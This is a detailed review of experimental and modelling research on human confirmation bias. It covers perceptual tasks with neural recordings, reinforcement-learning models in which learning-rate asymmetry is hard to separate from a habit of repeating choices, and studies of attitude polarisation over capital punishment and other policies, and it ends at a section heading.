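Rollwage and colleagues asked whether people resist contrary evidence more when they are surer of their first answer. Confidence normally rises with accuracy, so the researchers had to change confidence while keeping accuracy the same. In the first cloud, either 5% or 15% of the dots moved in the wrong direction, and the researchers added enough dots moving in the right direction to keep accuracy equal between the two conditions. The condition with more dots moving in both directions made the 28 participants in the first study slightly more confident, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but no more accurate.

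Participants whose confidence rose more also had a larger drop in how often they changed their minds after a second cloud (a correlation of −0.69). Two further studies, with 23 and 25 people, found the same relationship. But the researchers controlled which clouds people saw, not how strongly each person's confidence responded, so the correlation is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a difference between the two conditions would be.

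Changing one's mind less often may only reflect a stronger prior. To separate this from bias, the researchers used a drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that moves until it reaches one of two boundaries. A confident person might start the second total closer to the boundary for her first answer, which could simply reflect what she learned from the first cloud. Or the second cloud might move her total faster when it supports her first answer, which would be biased weighting. Each would produce a different pattern of response times. The second study found signs of both, and both grew with confidence.

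The third study used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The researchers trained a computer program to predict choices of left or right from brain activity during the first cloud, then applied it to activity during the second. After confident choices, the activity moved towards the correct answer if the second cloud agreed with the choice, but hardly moved if it disagreed.

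The design leaves another explanation open because both clouds always moved in the same direction, so contrary evidence arrived only after a mistake. If some mistakes came from lapses of attention, or from noise that made leftward motion look rightward for several seconds, people would probably judge the second cloud poorly too, even without favouring their first answer. Talluri and colleagues' 2018 experiment is less open to this objection because the second cloud could contradict a correct choice as well as a mistaken one.

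### Contrary evidence in the brain

People might neglect contrary evidence because they perceive it less precisely, or perceive it normally but use it less. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*. Their thirty participants saw twelve small discs per trial, one after another, each for a tenth of a second, at various angles to the left or right of a vertical line. A computer drew the angles from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20° and a centre within about 15° of the line. Participants used a joystick to indicate where they thought the centre was.

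In two of the four sessions, participants chose after the sixth disc whether the centre lay to the left or right. In the other two sessions, they pressed a button assigned in advance and then saw a cue that pointed to the correct side 75% of the time. Each person completed 928 trials of each kind, and both kinds used the same sequences of discs.

In this task, even an observer with perfect eyesight would give final estimates that lean towards her choice. Suppose the centre is at 0° but the first six discs happen to fall mostly on the right. She chooses right, and those discs also shift her final estimate to the right, by about 3° on average. Park and colleagues simulated such an observer and found this pattern. The cue does not have this effect, because it depends on the true centre and not on where the discs fell.

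Their main test therefore measured how closely the final estimates followed each disc, ignoring whether the estimates leaned left or right overall. The measure was mutual information, which is zero when knowing a disc's position reveals nothing about the final estimate. They calculated it separately for discs on the chosen or cued side and for discs on the other side, using only trials with a centre within 4° of the line. A centre far to one side would affect the discs, the choice and the estimate together, linking them even in an unbiased observer. With the 4° limit, simulated unbiased observers who were as accurate as the participants showed no gap between the two sides. Wider limits could produce false gaps, but these appeared for discs shown before the choice as well as after it.

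After the choice or cue, participants gave the seventh and eighth discs more weight in their final estimate when those discs agreed with the choice or cue. They showed no such bias for the other ten discs. The two affected discs together took about a third of a second.

The gap was larger after a choice than after a cue. On these trials the cue was right 67% of the time and participants' own choices 59%, so if anything they had better reason to trust the cue. Committing to an answer evidently strengthens the effect but is not required for it. However, the researchers had everyone do the cue sessions first, to discourage private choices during them, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the difference.

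The researchers used MEG to record how the brains of 29 of the participants responded to the discs, concentrating on visual areas of the parietal cortex, which helps to process where things are. Activity there carried as much information about the position of contrary discs as about that of agreeing ones. In the cue sessions, the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In the choice sessions, they were only about three times as likely, and the activity tended, if anything, to reflect the positions of contrary discs more clearly.

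Agreeable and contrary discs differed in how much of this information reached the final estimate. Park and colleagues measured the information about a disc that was present in both the brain activity and the participant's answer, and found more of it for agreeable discs. People with a larger gap in this measure also tended to show a larger gap in their behaviour. The gap in the measure partly restates the behavioural result, because the measure cannot exceed the information about the disc in the answer itself, which was already lower for contrary discs. The more informative result is that the brain registered contrary discs just as well as agreeable ones. But the researchers averaged their measures over separate components of the brain signal, and acknowledge that they could have missed a difference in the information the components carried together.

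Correcting the bias depends on the brain registering contrary evidence. This result suggests that it does, so Park and colleagues argue that suitable incentives or training could teach people to use that evidence. Their experiment tested neither remedy. The analysis also covered only the first half-second after each disc, so it does not show that the information is still available when someone stops to reconsider. Rollwage and colleagues suggest helping people to judge their own confidence better, but their studies did not test this.

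### Beliefs that affect perception

Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, propose that early beliefs influence how people perceive later evidence. In their account, the brain estimates what each image in a sequence shows and combines these estimates into a belief about the whole sequence. It also uses that belief to interpret the next image, which is sensible when images are unclear. But the interpretation then already includes the belief, so the brain has to subtract the belief before adding the interpretation to its running total. Lange and colleagues argue that the brain can only approximate this subtraction. In their simulations it subtracted too little, so early evidence counted more than once.

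Suppose all the striped patterns in a sequence tilt the same way, and a person puts the odds at 4 to 1 that they tilt left. The next pattern is unclear but favours left by 1.5 to 1, so the correct odds are now 6 to 1. If she counts a fifth of her earlier belief twice, measured in log odds, she arrives at 7.9 to 1. If the pattern instead favours right by 1.5 to 1, she arrives at 3.5 to 1, when the correct odds are 2.7 to 1. She seems to give a confirming pattern a weight of 1.7 and a disconfirming one a weight of 0.3. But, as with the urns, a weight of 1 on both patterns and 1.2 on her earlier belief describes her answers equally well.

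The account predicts a stronger effect when one pattern is a good guide to the next. If nine patterns in ten tilt the same way as the sequence, someone who is 80% sure of "left" should expect a 74% chance that the next pattern tilts left. If only six in ten do, the chance is 56%, which is so close to even that counting the expectation twice would have little effect.

Lange and colleagues tested this prediction on twelve observers, including some of the researchers themselves. The observers judged whether sequences of ten patterns tilted mainly left or right. They generally gave early patterns at least as much weight as late ones when the patterns were unclear but mostly agreed, and generally gave late patterns at least as much weight as early ones when the patterns were clear but often conflicted. All twelve shifted in the predicted direction, and the shift was statistically significant for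 nine individually.

Early patterns would also count for more if observers made up their minds partway through and ignored the rest. In a model that allowed for both this and self-reinforcing beliefs, the beliefs accounted for almost all of the extra weight on early patterns. Removing the tendency to stop early reduced that extra weight by only about 18%.

These observers answered only once, at the end of each sequence. Lange and colleagues suggest that committing to an answer earlier would make people more confident in it and so strengthen its influence on perception. This would fit Rollwage and colleagues' results on confidence.

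Park and colleagues think such an influence on perception is an unlikely cause of the bias they found, since contrary discs registered normally. However, Lange's account predicts little influence on perception in their experiment, because the discs were easy to see and only about 64% of them fell on the right when the centre was 7° to the right. The account therefore does not explain the neglect of contrary discs, but the experiment is not a strong test of it and does not refute it.

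### How strongly another person disagrees

A brain-imaging experiment cited by Park and colleagues used other people's opinions as the later evidence. The analysis included 31 people, who judged whether the asking price of a house was above or below a stated figure and bet between 1 and 60 cents on being right. They then saw what they believed were a partner's judgement and bet, after which they could change their own bet but not their judgement. An algorithm actually generated the partner's responses, which agreed with the participant half the time.

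Participants raised their bets by an average of 7.9 cents when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.6 cents when the partner disagreed. The size of the partner's bet, which indicated how sure the partner was, had a correlation of 0.27 with the participant's final bet when the two agreed and 0.05 when they disagreed. Participants remembered the partner's bets equally well in both cases, so they probably had not overlooked the bets of partners who disagreed. Activity in a part of the frontal cortex that monitors errors varied with the size of the partner's bet only when the partner agreed.

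However, bets are a rough measure of belief. A person who bets w cents and has a probability p of being right gains w(2p − 1) cents on average. If she cares only about her average winnings, she should bet the maximum when p is above one half and the minimum when it is below. Since she cannot switch her answer, she should bet one cent whether she is 55% or 95% sure that she was wrong. The bets could therefore hide some of the effect of strong disagreement, although the researchers' simulations of unbiased people did not reproduce the observed pattern.

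Being unable to switch may itself have made participants defend their answers. Fleming, Putten and Daw (2018) let people reverse their first judgement in a perceptual task and found no confirmation bias. But Rollwage and colleagues also let participants reverse their first judgement, and those participants still seemed to discount contrary evidence when they were confident.

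## Learning from rewards and the habit of repeating a choice

In many experiments on confirmation bias, participants choose repeatedly between two options that pay out with unknown probabilities. Researchers infer from these choices how much participants learned from each outcome, without asking what they believe. Psychologists call this task a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) used it in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, which reported the form of the bias that later studies dispute.

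Their participants saw pairs of symbols, picked one from each pair, and won or lost a point. In one kind of pair, each symbol won half the time. In another, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the third, one won 83% of the time and the other 17%, until the chances swapped halfway through the pair's 24 appearances. Twenty people saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, and another twenty also saw the outcome of the one they rejected.

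### The learning rule

The usual model of such choices gives each option a value, which is the person's running estimate of what it pays. After each outcome the value changes by this rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the surprise, which researchers call the prediction error. The learning rate lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the surprise the person takes in. Her choices then depend on the difference between the values:

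log odds of choosing A = β × (value of A − value of B)

A person with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always takes the option she values more.

To look for bias, researchers let the learning rate differ between confirming and disconfirming outcomes. An outcome is confirming if the chosen option did better than expected or the rejected one did worse, and disconfirming if the chosen option did worse or the rejected one did better. In the invented example below, two people choose A three times and see the outcomes of both options. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1. The even learner uses a rate of 0.25 for all outcomes, while the biased learner uses 0.35 for confirming outcomes and 0.15 for disconfirming ones.

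| Trial | Even learner's values: A / B | Biased learner's values: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1: A wins, B loses | 0.25 / −0.25 | 0.35 / −0.35 |
| 2: A loses, B wins | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.15 / −0.15 |
| 3: both win | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.02 |

On the second trial, for instance, the biased learner's value for A starts at 0.35 and changes by 0.15 × (−1 − 0.35), or about −0.20. By the end, each option has won twice. If β is 3, the biased learner has a 78% chance of choosing A next, while the even learner has a 43% chance because B's wins were more recent.

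Using the same learning rate for wins and losses is a looser standard than the Bayesian benchmark in the urn experiments. If the chances of winning never change, the best estimate of an option's value is the average of its outcomes. The learning rule produces that average only if the rate keeps falling as outcomes accumulate. A constant rate gives recent outcomes too much weight, even if it is the same for wins and losses.

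Palminteri and colleagues found that people who saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose learned more from wins than from losses, which could reflect a bias toward good news. Such a bias should also make people learn more from the rejected symbol's wins, but a group who saw both outcomes learned more from the chosen symbol's wins and the rejected symbol's losses. A model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming outcomes fitted their choices best. Participants with a larger fitted bias also did worse after the symbols' chances of winning were swapped, and they developed stronger preferences between symbols that paid equally well.

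### Learning evenly and repeating oneself

Someone who learns equally from confirming and disconfirming outcomes, but tends to repeat her choices, can appear to have the same bias when a model is fitted to her choices. Researchers usually model this tendency, called perseveration, with a trace for each option that records how often the person has chosen it lately. When she chooses an option, its trace moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the other option's trace shrinks by the same fraction. The model multiplies the difference between the traces by a weight φ and adds the result to the log odds of her next choice.

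Suppose that she has a learning rate of 0.25 for every outcome, a β of 3 and a φ of 2, and that a single choice raises the trace to 0.3. She chooses A for the first time and sees only its outcome. If A wins, the log odds that she repeats the choice are 3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.35, which is a probability of 79%. If A loses, they are −0.75 + 0.6, or −0.15, and the probability is 46%. A model with the right β but no term for repetition can fit both figures only with a learning rate of 0.45 for the win and 0.05 for the loss, so her reluctance to switch after losing would look like a failure to learn from the loss.

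Palminteri and colleagues had compared their model with one that allowed for repetition, but only of the most recent choice. A habit can build up over many choices. In the example, five choices of A in a row would bring its trace to 0.83. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, ran a similar task online with 143 people, who each did it both with and without seeing the rejected option's outcomes. When the model had no term for repetition, the fitted rates showed the familiar bias. The bias was smaller but still present when the model included the last choice, and disappeared when the model included a gradual trace.

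They also refitted the 2017 data. The bias disappeared among people who saw only the outcomes of their own choices. Among those who also saw the outcome of the option they had not chosen, it was much smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.03), so the conclusion that repetition "mainly governed" these choices fits the first group better than the second. In an older dataset by Niv and colleagues, from a task with risky and safe options, people learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, and this result held after the trace was added.

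Palminteri answered with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). It covered nine experiments from four papers, including Sugawara and Katahira's, with 363 people and 126,192 trials. Adding a gradual trace to the model significantly reduced the bias, but the bias remained in the pooled data and in most of the studies individually. On this evidence, people both repeat their choices and learn unevenly, provided the combined model can separate the two.

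### Bias that comes from the fitting

The combined model cannot reliably separate confirmation bias from a habit of repeating choices, according to Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*. They took ten experiments from the same four papers and fitted each participant's choices with a model that allowed repetition but forced the two learning rates to be equal. They then used the fitted models to simulate 1,001 sets of choices per participant. The simulated participants repeated choices as much as the real ones seemed to, but had no confirmation bias because their learning rates were equal. Fitting the combined model to the simulated choices in the usual way still produced an apparent confirmation bias in nearly every experiment and underestimated the repetition.

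Part of the error comes from how researchers usually fit the model. They combine the data with a starting assumption about each parameter, and they assume that φ is probably close to zero. With only a few hundred choices per person, this assumption pulls the estimate of φ down, and unequal learning rates then account for the remaining repetition. In simulations with known parameters, the usual method underestimated φ by 0.29 on average and overestimated the gap between the learning rates by 0.031. That overestimate is about 30% of the real gap, which Vidal-Perez and colleagues put at around 0.1 on average across the ten experiments.

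Dropping the starting assumptions reduced the false bias but did not remove it. Estimates of this kind are guaranteed to be accurate only with very large amounts of data. For one common design, the researchers found that the false bias stayed detectable until a simulated person had made about 7,000 choices, whereas most of the experiments had between 100 and 700. The false bias also doesn't cancel out in a group with equal numbers of people who like to repeat choices and people who like to switch. Repeaters produce a strong false confirmation bias, while switchers produce only a weak false bias in the opposite direction, so even a simulated group that leaned towards switching showed confirmation bias on average.

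The same problem affects comparisons between people. Studies have linked unequal learning rates to depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and gambling. If people with a disorder merely repeat their choices more than others do, the combined model may make them appear to learn less from bad outcomes.

To account for the false bias, Vidal-Perez and colleagues measure it and test whether the bias in the real data is larger. They fit the combined model, without starting assumptions, to the simulated learners who learn evenly, and pool the false gaps it finds. They then draw as many gaps from this pool as the experiment had participants, average them, and repeat the process 10,000 times. These averages show what to expect if everyone learned evenly but tended to repeat their choices. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as large as the average gap in the real data.

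Six of the ten experiments showed a significant gap between the learning rates under the usual method, and five did under the new test. When the researchers divided the gap by the sum of the two rates, to allow for some people learning faster overall, the number fell from eight under the usual method to four under the new test. Only three experiments showed a significant gap on both measures under the new test. One was the 2017 experiment in which people saw both outcomes. Its companion, in which they saw only the outcome of their own choice, showed no significant gap on either measure. Neither did either part of Sugawara and Katahira's study, which had by far the most participants. Pooled across all ten experiments, however, the bias was larger than any of the averages simulated to show what chance would produce (p < 0.001 on both measures).

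The pooled result is the best evidence so far that people learn unevenly from their choices, and a failure to find this in an experiment with 20 or 30 people is weak evidence against it. But the test rules out only even learning combined with this kind of repetition. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list other processes that make people stick with a choice. Learning rates may fall as people gain experience, so that a late run of losses barely changes an early preference. Or a person who sees A win may lower their estimate of B without having seen B's outcome. The researchers suspect that some of these processes can also be mistaken for uneven learning.

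### Signs in the choices themselves

Researchers have also looked for patterns of choice that would reveal the bias without fitting a model. The 2017 study found two, strong preferences between equally good options and slow adjustment after the options' chances of reward swapped. But Vidal-Perez and colleagues found both patterns when they simulated unbiased learners who tend to repeat their choices. A third sign is preferring an option that randomly wins or loses a point to one that always gives zero, since a biased learner gives the wins more weight. A habit of repeating choices does not produce this preference, and in the simulations it could hide it by pushing learners towards the safe option. The preference also appeared only when the simulated bias was stronger than experiments suggest it is.

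A fourth sign that people learn more from wins than from losses involves choosing the same option twice in a row. A win on the second choice should reduce the influence of the first outcome more than a loss would. But learners who tend to repeat their choices also show this pattern in the ordinary task, where the chances of winning stay fixed.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore propose a different task, with four options whose payoffs follow bell curves. Two options average 2 points and two average 1 point. In each pair, one option varies more (a standard deviation of 1) than the other (0.5). During training, participants always choose between an option that averages 2 and one that averages 1, and they see both payoffs. They soon settle on the better option each time. Then, without further feedback, they choose between the two options that average 2 and between the two that average 1.

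A person with a confirmation bias gives extra weight to high payoffs from options she chooses and to low payoffs from options she rejects. Both kinds of payoff are more extreme when an option varies widely, so the bias shifts her estimate of that option more. If she learns in small steps, and learns 7/3 as fast from confirming payoffs as from disconfirming ones, her estimates for the two options that average 2 will settle near 2.34 for the variable one and 2.17 for the steady one. For the two that average 1, which she rejects, they will settle near 0.66 for the variable one and 0.83 for the steady one. She should therefore prefer the variable option in the better pair and the steady option in the worse pair. Someone who learns equally from both kinds of payoff has no reason to prefer either option in a pair, even if she tends to repeat her choices, because she chose the two better options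 about equally often in training. Someone who simply likes risk would choose the variable option in both pairs.

So far, the support for this task comes from simulations. The preferences it tests for will be weak if the bias is small, and other preferences could cancel them out. For example, someone who avoids risks when doing well and takes them when doing badly would show the opposite pattern.

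### When uneven learning earns more

A person who learns more from outcomes that confirm her choices will misjudge what the options are worth, but she may still earn more. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, simulated learners who saw the outcomes of both options on every trial, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0. When choices were noisy, learners with higher learning rates for confirming outcomes earned more than those with equal rates. This held whether the chances of winning stayed fixed, swapped once or three times, or drifted. With fixed chances, the biased learners also beat learners who kept a perfect running average, by 1.6% to 5.5% depending on the noise. Without noise, the running average did better by about 0.2%.

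The advantage comes from exaggerating the difference between the options. If one option wins 65% of the time and the other 35%, an accurate learner sees a gap of 0.30. If her choices are fairly noisy (β = 3.3), she picks the better option 73% of the time. If she believed the gap was 0.60, she would pick it 88% of the time. The table uses Lefebvre and colleagues' formulas to show where values settle on average for a person who always takes the option she values more.

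| Confirming / disconfirming rate | Values if she favours the better option: better / worse | Values if she favours the worse option: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.35 | she soon changes her mind |
| 0.35 / 0.15 | 0.81 / 0.19 | 0.44 / 0.56 |
| 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.83 |

In the middle row, a mistaken preference can last for a while, but the two values are so close that a short run of luck will reverse them. In the bottom row, the mistaken values are 0.66 apart, so the mistake is much harder to reverse. As in Rabin and Schrag's model of misreading, an error can sustain itself only above a threshold. Here, the confirming rate must be more than 1.86 times the disconfirming rate, and this threshold rises with the true difference between the options.

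Lefebvre and colleagues also found that the learning rates fitted to most participants in the 2017 study were close to the most profitable ones, and took this as a sign that people are biased because bias earns them more. But the model had no term for repeating a choice, so it probably exaggerated the bias. The participants with the largest fitted bias also did worse after the chances of reward swapped.

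The benefit also depends on which outcomes people see. When Lefebvre and colleagues' learners saw only the outcome of their own choice, learning more from wins than from losses helped if both options won less than half the time. It hurt if both won more than half the time, because losses were then rarer and more informative.

In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024; journal version 2025) asked whether uneven learning or perseveration is more useful under these conditions. They simulated 1,000 learners competing over 200 generations. In each generation, the 50 that chose the better option least often left no descendants, and the 50 that chose it most often left two each. Learning rates, choice noise and the tendency to repeat could all evolve, so they did not have to fix the amount of noise in advance.

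| Setting | Runs in which learners came to learn more from wins | Runs in which they came to repeat choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% or 25% of the time | 100% | 52% |
| Wins 95% or 45% of the time | 36% | 80% |
| Two long blocks of 80 trials | 100% | 100% |
| Chances swap once | 84% to 100% | 0% |
| Chances swap 31 times | 0% | 0% |

Learning more from wins was useful in most settings, but learners did better by giving losses more weight when the options' chances of winning swapped every few trials. Repetition helped mainly in long or easy tasks, where a learner has probably found the better option and only needs to ignore occasional bad luck. Whenever the chances could swap, a tendency to alternate between options evolved instead. These results give a reason why learning unevenly from wins and losses might persist, but they do not show that people learn this way, and the learners faced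 only one kind of setting at a time.

### Favouring a choice and favouring a belief

In all these models, an outcome is confirming if it supports the option the person has just chosen. Elsewhere in research on confirmation bias, a signal is confirming if it supports what the person thinks is more likely. The two definitions usually agree because people mostly choose the option they value more, but they can differ when choices are partly random. After the second trial in the first table, the even learner values B slightly more than A, yet she chooses A. When A then wins, the win supports her choice but counts against her belief that B is better.

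Palminteri and colleagues noted this difference, and wrote that they were extending the idea of confirmation bias from prior beliefs to current choices. In *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (2022), Palminteri and Lebreton argue that changing a belief and changing a value are distorted in the same basic ways. The similarity makes a common cause plausible, but two processes can have similar effects for different reasons.

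In some of the trials in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, participants had no say in which option was selected, and the bias appeared only when they chose freely. This does not establish that the bias depends on choice rather than belief, because a bias towards beliefs could produce the same result. Suppose the experimenter picks the option a participant favours on half of the forced trials and the other option on the rest. A win then confirms her belief half the time and contradicts it half the time, and so does a loss. Her average learning rates for wins and losses would be equal even if she always gave more weight to outcomes that confirmed her belief. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to analyse the forced trials separately according to which option the participant valued more.

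Other studies define the bias by belief. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* uses a cue to lead participants to expect more or less pain, and counts an outcome as confirming if it departs from their expectation in the direction the cue suggested. Participants make no choice, so a habit of repeating choices could not explain a difference in learning rates. Experiments on reward learning support a narrower conclusion, that people probably learn somewhat more from outcomes that suggest the choice they just made was right.

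## Mixed evidence about beliefs people already hold

In most experiments with balls, dots and rewards, participants form their beliefs minutes or seconds before the researchers test them. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) instead studied people's existing beliefs about capital punishment. They gave supporters and opponents the same two conflicting studies, and both sides reported holding their views more strongly afterwards. This is the best-known evidence for polarisation, in which people with opposite views move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

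### Two conflicting studies of capital punishment

Lord and colleagues asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they supported capital punishment, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought research was on their side. They then picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents whose answers were strong and consistent.

Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. One followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which result and which result came first, so neither the method nor the order consistently favoured one side.

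The students read each study in two stages. First they saw a card with the result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read about the method and the criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and rated the change in their views again.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents of capital punishment (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2018). The table gives average answers from both experiments, which they compare in their online appendix. A positive change means participants became more favourable to capital punishment.

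| Rating, from −8 to 8 | 1979: supporters / opponents | 2014: supporters / opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 / −2.1 | 4.0 / −1.5 |
| How convincing: study that found none | −1.8 / 0.1 | −0.1 / 0.7 |
| Reported change after the result "deterrence" | 1.3 / 0.4 | 2.9 / −0.4 |
| Reported change after the result "no deterrence" | −0.7 / −0.9 | 0.2 / −2.7 |
| Total reported change after the details of both | 1.5 / −1.7 | 2.6 / −3.1 |

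The figures show that both sides rated the study they disagreed with more harshly, and that both reported moving towards the view they already held. These two findings need separate evidence. In 1979 most of the reported movement apart came after students read the studies' methods and criticisms. When they had seen only the results, both sides reported moving in the direction each result pointed, but further for the result they agreed with. This left supporters 0.6 points more favourable to capital punishment and opponents 0.5 points less favourable. After reading the methods and criticisms, supporters said that both studies had made them more supportive, and opponents said that both had made them more opposed. The criticisms may have given them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked. In 2014, however, the reported movement apart had already reached its full size when participants had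 seen only the results.

Many other researchers have also found that people rate evidence more harshly when it contradicts their beliefs. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, describe a study in which parapsychologists and their critics each gave lower ratings to research on extrasensory perception that disagreed with them. In another study, on the death penalty, participants' ratings followed their prior views unless they expected the researchers to compare their ratings with an expert panel's. This suggests that people can rate evidence more evenly when they have a reason to. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats unequal ratings as well established and examines whether moral conviction affects how people judge scientific experts.

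### Asking people how much they have changed

The evidence that supporters and opponents moved further apart is weaker, because Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views again. A supporter who has just spent half an hour defending capital punishment may feel surer of it and report a change, even if she would describe her position the same way as before.

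Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) tested this in four studies. Participants rated essays on two controversial issues unequally, and they reported that their views on capital punishment had moved further apart. But according to Gerber and Green, this movement disappeared when Miller and colleagues compared opinions measured before and after the reading. Essays that participants wrote about their views afterwards also showed hardly any sign of the reported changes. When Munro and Ditto (1997) used evidence about stereotypes of gay people, participants again reported polarisation, but direct measurement showed none.

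A few studies did find polarisation when they measured it directly. Gerber and Green list three, and only one of them, by Pomerantz and colleagues (1995), concerned capital punishment. In another, 11 Christian believers became firmer in their faith after accepting an invented report that archaeologists had disproved the Resurrection, while 8 non-believers became more sceptical. In the third, women who drank coffee and women who did not both read evidence that coffee causes a breast disease. Both groups moved in the same direction, becoming more convinced of the link, though the non-drinkers moved further. The non-drinkers also became more convinced after reading evidence against the link, which is hard to explain on any theory.

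Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, reported polarisation over affirmative action and gun control, especially among people with the strongest prior views. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, suggest that "polarisation" covers two different changes. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, while others move from a neutral position to a moderate one. Kuhn and Lao found that the first change happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often.

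Measuring views twice can mislead when researchers select people for their strong opinions. Suppose a woman's answers vary between 5 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and she gets into the study because she happened to answer 7. Her next answer will probably be lower even if she reads nothing in between. This drift towards the middle could hide real polarisation or be mistaken for persuasion. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), researchers gave 187 undergraduates one-sided information about the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed, and supporters did not change significantly. Without a group that read nothing, it is hard to know how much of the opponents' change came from the information.

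### Assigning the evidence at random

Guess and Coppock argue that comparing the same people before and after is misleading however researchers measure change, because everyone in the 1979 design read the same mixed evidence. Their solution is to randomly vary the evidence given to people who start on the same side. If some supporters read two favourable reports and others read two unfavourable ones, both groups' answers will shift towards the middle, and both will misjudge their own changes, to about the same extent, so any remaining difference between the groups comes from the reports.

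Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three experiments. In the first, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, 2,122 people from a nationally representative US sample saw a graph suggesting that strict gun laws go with less gun violence, a graph suggesting the opposite, or no graph. In the second, 1,169 online participants watched two videos about the minimum wage. The third used reports like those in the 1979 death penalty study and had 686 online participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Each participant read two reports, which could be favourable to the death penalty, unfavourable or inconclusive.

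The table shows the estimated effects, adjusted for participants' earlier views or personal characteristics. The effects are relative to people who saw no graph in the gun experiment, and to people who saw one item on each side in the other two.

| Outcome: favourable / unfavourable evidence | Opponents of the policy | Supporters of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | +2 / −3 | +1 / −7 |
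| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 / −$0.70 | +$1.40 / −$1.70 |
| Belief that capital punishment reduces crime (7-point scale) | +0.62 / −0.40 | +0.24 / −0.72 |
| Support for capital punishment (7-point scale) | +0.15 / −0.08 | +0.03 / −0.65 |

Every figure is in the direction the evidence would suggest. Across all the outcomes Guess and Coppock measured, 23 of 24 estimates were in that direction, and the exception was close to zero. Eleven were individually significant. In the second and third experiments, smaller effects remained at least ten days later. When the researchers compared people who had read different death-penalty reports, they also reached the same conclusion whether they used self-reported or measured change.

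These results count strongly against backlash, in which people move away from the evidence they have just seen. According to Guess and Coppock, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) found that some corrections of false political claims strengthened belief in those claims, but Wood and Porter (2018) tried 36 versions of the experiment and found this effect in only one. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that a minority of people could still show backlash even if the average does not.

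A person can have a strong confirmation bias without ever showing backlash. Someone who gives confirming evidence a weight of 0.8 and disconfirming evidence a weight of 0.4 still moves toward whichever side each piece of evidence supports. Her bias shows only when she sees equally strong evidence on both sides, because the confirming evidence then outweighs the disconfirming evidence. After seeing mixed evidence, supporters and opponents with this bias would each move further toward their own side. The relevant comparison is therefore between people who saw mixed evidence and people who saw none.

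Guess and Coppock's regressions include that comparison. Their minimum-wage experiment had a control group of 93 people who watched videos about dull legal requirements. Compared with this group, opponents who saw one video on each side wanted a minimum wage $0.60 higher, and supporters wanted one $0.49 higher. Both may have moved upward because the favourable videos were better or mentioned higher figures. On a seven-point question about raising the wage, opponents became 0.34 points less favourable and supporters 0.07 points less, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

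In the death-penalty experiment, the group closest to a control group read two inconclusive reports. Compared with that group, mixed reports raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, so again there was no sign of polarisation. But the test is less precise than the experiment's size suggests. Replacing two unfavourable reports with two favourable ones moved each side by about one point. If people gave confirming reports twice the weight of disconfirming ones, mixed reports would widen the gap between the two sides by only about a third of a point. The margin of error on the gap is nearly half a point either way, so a bias of that size could have gone undetected.

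One result from the minimum-wage experiment fits polarisation better. Among people who saw the two older presenters, one on each side, preferred wages were more spread out than in the control group, with a standard deviation of $4.28 compared with $2.77. Guess and Coppock point out that spread also increases when everyone moves in the right direction but some move further than others. The other three groups that saw a video on each side had standard deviations between $2.94 and $3.32.

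In several rows of the table, people seem to have moved further after seeing evidence against their view than after seeing evidence for it, the reverse of confirmation bias. The scales probably explain part of this. About 93% of gun-control supporters in the group without a graph still favoured stricter laws when the researchers asked again, so a favourable graph could hardly raise the figure. Opponents of capital punishment averaged about 1.8 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had almost no room to become more opposed. Their answers about deterrence averaged about 2.5, so that question is a better test of whether they would move away from favourable evidence.

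### Moving together while disagreeing about the evidence

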